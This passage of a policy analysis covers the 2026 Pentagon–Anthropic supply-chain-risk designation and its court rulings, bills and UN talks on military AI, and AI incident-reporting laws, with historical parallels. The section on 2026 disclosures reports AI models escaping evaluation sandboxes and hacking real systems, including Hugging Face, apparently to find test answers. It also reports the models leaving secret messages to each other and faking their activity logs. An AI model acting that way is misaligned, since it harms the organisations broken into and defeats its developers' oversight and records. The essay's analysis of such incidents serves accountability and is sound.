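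The clause permits a great deal because no US statute bans autonomous weapons. The main limit is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating". At the time, the Pentagon was asking to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion.

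Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contract language by email from December to early March. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

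The two threats seem hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the other that it is essential to it. Hegseth never carried out the second threat, so no court has decided whether the Act can force a developer to supply a model on terms the developer rejects.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses were beyond what today's technology can do safely and reliably. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

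The government has a stronger case than Hegseth's posts suggest. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, was the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

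Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call during a missile attack. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

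The other example was a real operation, which press reports identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. An Anthropic executive apparently questioned Claude's role in it while talking to a Pentagon software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Before the designations, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

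### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and the contract barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After a public backlash, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

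In a memo to his staff that reached the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He had a competitor's motive, but the weapons clause is weak because it forbids only what some other rule already forbids, and Directive 3000.09 forbids rather little. OpenAI has responded to such criticism by saying that the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a looser directive later would not loosen the contract, but this protection is limited by how strict the directive was at signing.

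The way OpenAI deploys its models may be a stronger safeguard than the wording of its agreement. OpenAI said it would run them only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and with security-cleared staff involved. A drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its connection cannot depend on a model in a distant data centre. The filters also give OpenAI more control over a system in use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, which is awkward given what the government later argued against Anthropic.

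### Two designations under two laws

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Agencies with no military role, including the housing finance regulator, complied within days.

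The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude risky technology suppliers. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic filed two lawsuits because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
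|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Much of her reasoning rests on how the Pentagon runs Claude. Once Anthropic hands over the model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The ban on the two disputed uses was only a promise in a contract, because Anthropic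 had no technical means of enforcing it on Claude Gov.

The Pentagon first justified the designation by saying that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. In court it backed away from this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage. The Pentagon's security agency had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the two restrictions were already in force. On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." In April, soon after calling Anthropic an intolerable risk, officials were discussing uses for Mythos with the company. Lin concluded that the government wanted to "make a public example out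 of Anthropic" for criticising it, and that this violated the First Amendment. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting before the company could respond.

Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic had the weakest legal basis. The statute covers certain sensitive national-security systems and does not let the Pentagon order a contractor to stop using Claude for unrelated business.

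Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. Her ruling protects a developer from punishment for its views but does not entitle it to a contract on the developer's terms. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, she also issued a permanent injunction.

### The appeals court's reasoning

The case over the other designation went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States had gone to war with Iran within days of the original dispute.

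In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. The 2018 Act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data from it, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation in order to spy on, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas concluded that this training manipulates Claude's design and that the refusals deny the user a function.

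Anthropic replied that the Act is about saboteurs, and that the company had imposed its restrictions openly and in good faith. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" but held that motives do not matter under the Act. He reconciled his ruling with Lin's on the ground that the statute in her case refers to an adversary who subverts a system, which implies hostility, while the Act refers to any person who manipulates a product.

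The majority worried mainly about what Anthropic could build into a model before delivering it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's view that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". The government had dropped its claim about tampering after deployment, but this did not help Anthropic. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

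Whoever trains a model largely decides what it will refuse, and a buyer cannot find every refusal by testing. Davidson's worry about secret loyalties rests on the same fact. But this is true of every developer, as the government conceded in California. Anthropic had at least told its customer which uses it objected to and negotiated over them, which a developer planning to betray the army would be unlikely to do.

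There was also little evidence that Claude had failed the government. The majority said that restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The incident the government raised repeatedly in California concerned the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public-health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency was unhappy with the result.

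The Act also allows a designation only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court thought that cancelling the contract, which looks less intrusive, would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much if the Pentagon had given the same reasons. It also accepted that the Pentagon wanted a "clean break" without having to review Claude's uses system by system. On due process, it held that the Pentagon could act first and hear the company's objections afterwards because the need was urgent.

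The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, but their findings on retaliation are much harder to reconcile. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument from the timeline. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. Because the Pentagon acted only when he rejected the clause, the majority concluded that the refusal, not the speech, was the cause.

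That is a good argument, but a memo Michael wrote on 2 March to justify the designation counts against it. He listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised its "risk level". If press statements made the company a greater security risk, it is hard to argue that its speech played no part in the designation.

### The dissent and what the ruling lets the government do

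Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had misread the Act. A general phrase at the end of a list normally takes its meaning from the items before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious tampering, so she would have limited it to subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor that insists on a lawful restriction must give in to the Pentagon or risk being officially labelled a threat to national security. Because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation, she did not need to decide the free-speech claim.

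Lawyers for government contractors have noticed that the ruling could apply widely. A software company can "deny" the government a function if it can cut off customers who don't pay, and it can "manipulate" its product if it sends out updates. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm that won't send unprotected staff into a war zone is now a supply-chain risk too. OpenAI's safety filters seem to fit the definition at least as well as Claude's training does, but OpenAI is protected for now because the Pentagon is satisfied with it.

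Anthropic has been able to afford to refuse. It told the appeals court that it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and perhaps billions, but its reported valuation had passed $900 billion by the time of the ruling. A start-up that depended on defence customers could not have kept refusing. The loss also extends beyond direct sales, because a contractor unsure whether its accounting software counts as part of a defence contract may stop using Claude altogether.

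A leader planning to seize power would want weapons that need no willing soldiers and the means to watch the whole population. The two uses Anthropic refused are close to these, which is worrying for anyone who fears the government more than the developers. But a company that can veto military uses also holds power that nobody elected it to hold, and its conditions may be less benign next time.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers nearly every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported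 the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026).

Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear Anthropic's, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision on rehearing by early December, so the designation remained in force.

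### Bills that would bind the military

Congress could settle the question by forbidding the military to use AI in certain ways. The law would apply equally to Claude, OpenAI's models and anything the Pentagon built itself. "Any lawful use" would then exclude those uses, and no company would have to risk its business to prevent them.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, takes this approach. It would prohibit the Pentagon from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The first two prohibitions are essentially Anthropic's two conditions. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act and a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also regulate the military as the user of AI. Representative Sam Liccardo tried to protect the supplier instead, but his amendment against government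 retaliation toward companies that restrict risky uses of their technology failed.

Congress usually passes such rules through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill it has passed every year for decades. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 by 18 votes to 9 on 12 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the panel approved rules for both AI and autonomous weapons. The same bill would let the Pentagon set up a separate command for autonomous systems, so the committee was also preparing for the military to have many more of these weapons.

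The bill then stalled in the Senate on 14 July, when a 50–46 vote on opening debate fell short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 to 206. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, that version would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. The programme would help officials learn from failures but would not prohibit any use of AI.

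In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include robust guardrails in the final text. Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, reports that negotiators were still working on that text in late November. None of the proposed limits on the military's use of AI had become law by early December. Support in Congress for the new command was also weakening, though the Pentagon was going ahead with plans to establish it by October 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

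Any separate bill that has not passed by early January expires with the current Congress, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more receptive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count Democratic majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. President Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

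A law that binds the military also needs someone to check that the military obeys it. Suppliers are badly placed to do this. Anthropic, for example, could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude. The Government Accountability Office audits the executive branch for Congress, and in October 2026 it reported on how well the Pentagon follows its own AI guidelines, but it can only recommend changes. Courts could order them, but someone with standing to sue would first have to find out about a secret programme, and the April ruling suggests that judges will be reluctant to interfere during a war.

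### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The expert group on the subject had a mandate through 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement, but not to negotiate a treaty. The group works by consensus, so any one military power can block a text. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but in late 2025 the United States and Russia were among the few countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons.

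The group's drafts would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and require human judgement and control over the rest. These duties would fall on states and would bind a developer only once its government had written them into national law. Congress did this for chemical weapons by making private work on them a crime.

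## Reporting duties and what a report can prove

A government that has banned private weapons work still has to find out whether anyone is doing it. Making developers report on themselves is the cheapest way to start, and lawmakers regulating AI have mostly relied on it so far. But the reports required by the main AI reporting laws would not show that a developer was building weapons, and under any law a dishonest company can leave things out. A report is much more useful when someone can compare it with other evidence.

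### How a declaration works

Suppose a law required Larkfield, the invented drone-software company, to declare its military capabilities. The law would have to define which companies must report, usually by setting a size threshold, and count subsidiaries toward it so that Larkfield could not avoid reporting by splitting itself up. It would also list what Larkfield must declare, such as its drones, factories and data centres, and the models it trains for military customers. Larkfield would file a report every three months and again within days of any major change. A senior executive would sign each report, which would go to an office with enough engineers to understand it.

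The office could then check whether the numbers add up. Say Larkfield starts the quarter with 500 drones and declares that it made 2,000, sold 1,700 and scrapped 50. It should have 750 left. If inspectors count 600, Larkfield has to explain where the other 150 went. Nuclear inspectors do the same arithmetic with uranium and plutonium. The office could also check the declared sales against customers' records.

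Computing power allows a similar check. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and run at 40% of capacity, together they perform about 10²⁶ operations in a month. That is roughly the amount of training computation at which California's AI law starts to apply, so a developer that could not account for one month of its chips' time might have trained an undeclared model.

A declaration also makes it easier to prove an offence. A prosecutor who found 150 extra drones in a shed would only have to show that the shed was not on Larkfield's list, instead of having to prove that Larkfield meant to fight with them. US law already makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency about something material, whether or not the lie covers up another crime. In 2004 a jury convicted the businesswoman Martha Stewart of lying to investigators about a share sale, although prosecutors never charged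 her with insider trading.

The duty to report should fall on the company, not on its executives personally. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for possessing an unregistered firearm because registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. Corporations have no right against self-incrimination, so Larkfield could not use this defence even if an executive signed the form on its behalf.

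None of this helps if Larkfield keeps 10,000 drones in an undeclared warehouse and buys the parts through another firm, because its declared numbers would still be consistent. After 1991, Iraq left its biological weapons programme out of its declarations for about four years. A company that cheats carefully will mostly declare what it has no need to hide, so inspectors also need information that the company did not supply.

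A complete declaration also shows the government everything a developer could do for an army. People who worry about the government should want the legislature to receive it as well as the executive, so that a president cannot use it privately to decide which company to pressure.

### What AI developers have to report

The US federal government briefly had a reporting requirement that came closer to a declaration than anything now in force. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and how the models performed in safety tests, including tests of whether they could help make biological weapons or find software flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their locations.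 In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

Most current reporting duties start when something goes wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California followed that September with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). New York has also passed a law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

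| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enforcement against general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident" | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
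| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California's law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a critical safety incident can be theft or loss of control of a model that results in injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it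 involved the developer's internal use of the model.

The public will see little of what developers report, because the reports are exempt from California's public-records law, though the state may pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). From 2027 the emergency office will publish annual summaries without company names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). A developer that fails to report or makes a materially false statement about its compliance can face a civil fine.

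New York's deadline is much shorter, but it runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that took a month to decide this could still claim to have reported on time. Governor Kathy Hochul's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), also lets a developer state the limits of its knowledge when an unrelated party has modified the model.

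The EU defines a serious incident by its results, which DLA Piper (2025) lists as a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission has published a form for reporting these incidents and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should make companies less reluctant to file. The AI Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ operations, so the AI Office at least knows which large models exist.

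None of these three laws generally requires a developer to disclose weapons work. Larkfield could train a model to choose targets and install it in 10,000 drones without having an incident to report, as long as the drones stayed in their warehouse and did what Larkfield wanted. Incident reports reveal accidents, so they would not reveal a secret weapons programme that went as planned.

A lesser-known part of SB 53 comes closest to an exception. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state agency Cal OES, quotes the requirement that large developers send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The statute defines catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out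 without meaningful human oversight. A developer that assessed these risks honestly might disclose something of military interest. But it would be summarising its own assessment, and the definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so the summary could omit Pentagon work. Registration as an arms maker remains a more direct way for the US government to learn who is making weapons.

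### What developers disclosed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently in search of the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Days later, OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible, and it disclosed this on 21 July.

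OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities. It also told the European Commission before going public, and Anthropic soon did the same with its own incidents, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency official, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the state treated the models' behaviour as part of an evaluation.

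The second reason is open to argument. SB 53 excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. Outside investigators found that the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. But the incident would be reportable only if the deception also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and California left that judgement to OpenAI.

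The faked logs are a problem for any reporting law because a developer normally writes its report from its own records. If a model can alter those records, the developer may file a false report without knowing it.

Anthropic's disclosure shows how much reporting depends on whether a company looks for incidents. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July and had found all three cases by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the company that had built the tests and the three victims on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The two victims it had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

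Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its logs may never have anything to report. Even a company that searches can miss incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in records its first search had not covered. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a critical commentary, notes that the company had also blamed the misconfiguration in a letter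 to Congress, and later backed away from that explanation. A short reporting deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to correct the report later, because officials may otherwise rely on the company's first explanation.

Some disclosures came from outside the developer responsible. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5, the model in one of Anthropic's three cases, had also taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges this. Mission Local adds that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A lack of reports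 to the state could mean that nothing reportable had happened or that a company had chosen not to report an incident.

The European response went further because the AI Office can demand answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, the office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers to such a request can be fined for that alone. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers the incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act's definition depends on harm that has already happened, so it may not cover an escape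 that someone stops in time.

California is trying to close this gap. In September Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to propose adding loss-of-control incidents to the reporting duty, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations of 18 November, described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), also call for independent testing throughout training and deployment. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen SB 53. These changes would produce many more reports of models misbehaving, but a developer whose models designed weapons as instructed would still not have to report it.

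### What an outside reader found missing

Anthropic publishes much more than SB 53 requires. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section of more than 60 pages on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue ends their developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then reviewed the argument.

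Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

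A member of the public could therefore have read every published page and thought the monitoring was better than it was. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, but a company with more to hide could have used that right.

More access made a difference again in November, when METR reviewed a different section, on AI that automates AI research. This time it had a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a related study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked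 out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from that study because it might have helped competitors. Outsiders cannot check that evidence, so they have to trust METR much as they once had to trust Anthropic.

The reviews covered misalignment and automated research, not weapons work. A weapons declaration would be a harder case, because a company has its own reasons to want to know whether its models are misaligned, while an executive who is building a private arsenal already knows about it and wants to keep it secret. METR could find weak arguments and missing evidence in what Anthropic gave it, but even a careful reading would not have revealed a factory that the report left out.

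Still, candid reports can reveal things that a regulator would want to know and outsiders would struggle to discover. In the same risk report, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that filters meant to stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons had not been running on many contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this the report's most serious disclosure.

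### Japan's Pacific islands

After the First World War, the League of Nations placed Germany's former colonies under the administration of other powers. Article 22 of its Covenant required each power to report annually on the territory it administered. Japan received the Marianas (except Guam), the Carolines and the Marshalls. The terms of its mandate banned military and naval bases, fortifications, and military training of the islanders for anything except internal policing and local defence.

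A commission of experts in Geneva read the reports and questioned a Japanese representative about them, but it could not visit the islands. In 1932 its members asked about rumours of a naval base and heavy spending on the harbour at Saipan. The representative denied any military purpose and said the harbour was for commercial shipping. The commission could learn little from this answer, because a harbour that can take sugar freighters can also take warships.

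Japan announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League, but it kept the islands and went on sending reports for several years. It also discouraged foreign visitors. By the time it entered the Second World War, it had military airfields and a major naval base at Truk, in the Carolines. In December 1941 aircraft from Saipan bombed the American island of Guam.

The historian Mark Peattie found little evidence of serious Japanese fortification before the late 1930s, although some of the earlier harbours and airfields had clear military uses. If he is right, many of the denials in Japan's early reports were true, and foreign governments had no good way of knowing it. An honest developer would have the same problem. It could accurately declare every one of its ordinary robot factories and still be unable to convince a suspicious government, which might then demand far more control than it needed.

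### The East India Company

The East India Company is a closer parallel because it was a private company with an army. By the early 1770s it ruled Bengal, was close to bankruptcy and needed a government loan. In return for the loan, the Regulating Act of 1773 made its directors send ministers copies of letters from India within 14 days of receiving them. Those about revenue went to the Treasury, and those about civil and military affairs to a secretary of state.

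The government could now read about the Company's wars, but this duty gave it no power to stop them. The Act also required the Company's government in Bombay to get approval from Calcutta before starting a war, except in an emergency. In 1775 Bombay made a treaty with one claimant to power in the Maratha state and went to war on his behalf without that approval. The fighting lasted, with interruptions, until 1782. Letters between India and London often took about six months, so ministers learned of decisions too late to change them.

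In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed going further by giving control of the Company to commissioners named by Parliament. His opponents said this would hand the Company's enormous patronage to his political allies, and the bill failed in the House of Lords. People who now worry about a government taking over AI developers make much the same objection.

William Pitt's India Act of 1784 was a compromise that let the East India Company's directors keep control of most appointments but created a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other privy councillors. The Board could see the Company's papers and approve or rewrite its orders on civil and military matters. The Act also declared conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation" and restricted the Governor-General's power to start wars.

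The conquests continued anyway. Richard Wellesley, Governor-General from 1798 to 1805, fought Mysore and the Marathas and greatly expanded the Company's territory. Distance helped him, as did ministers who feared France and supported some of his wars. By one common estimate, the Company had about 260,000 soldiers in 1803, roughly twice as many as the British army.

Requiring approval gave ministers a power that reports alone had not given them, but it restrained the Company only when they wanted restraint and could act in time. Either condition could fail with AI. A government that wants a developer's weapons has little reason to refuse permission, and a company whose AI systems do years of research in a few months could advance far between quarterly reports. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown ended the Company's private army by taking it over, along with the Company's territories.

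### Voluntary returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or holding biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce suspicion. The reporting forms now cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories, relevant laws and past weapons programmes.

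The treaty does not penalise members that send no report, and for most of the system's history fewer than half of the members sent one. About 80 of roughly 180 members reported in the late 2010s, and a little over 100 of nearly 190 have done so in recent years. A small United Nations office in Geneva collects the reports but does not check whether they are true. Some governments publish their reports, while others let only fellow members read them.

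Participation is a weak measure because the worst violator took part. The Soviet Union sent returns from the first exchange in 1987 while it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In its return for 1992, Russia admitted that an offensive programme had existed, but left out a great deal. By then Western governments had learned much about the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who defected to Britain in 1989.

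The returns have some value because others can ask about the laboratories a government lists, and can ask it to explain a new one that appears in satellite images but not on the form. AI legislators should not expect more than this from voluntary reporting. Developers with nothing to hide would mostly fill in the forms, but one that doesn't report might be hiding weapons or might just be short of staff.

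### Employees who know the report is false

Pasechnik could expose Biopreparat because he had worked there. An employee may know about an undeclared warehouse and can tell inspectors where to look. Executives also have to consider the risk of exposure before they lie, because a large secret programme needs many people to keep quiet.

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also bars retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law, and lets them sue, but these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A warehouse worker who noticed crates of armed drones would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct and might not help if the drones were legal. New York's legislators removed the whistleblower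 protections from the RAISE Act before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so employees there also depend on general employment law.

The EU offers a more practical tool, a secure inbox for reports to the AI Office. Engineers, contractors and others who work with a developer can write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). The follow-up questions matter because a single anonymous tip rarely contains enough detail to justify an investigation.

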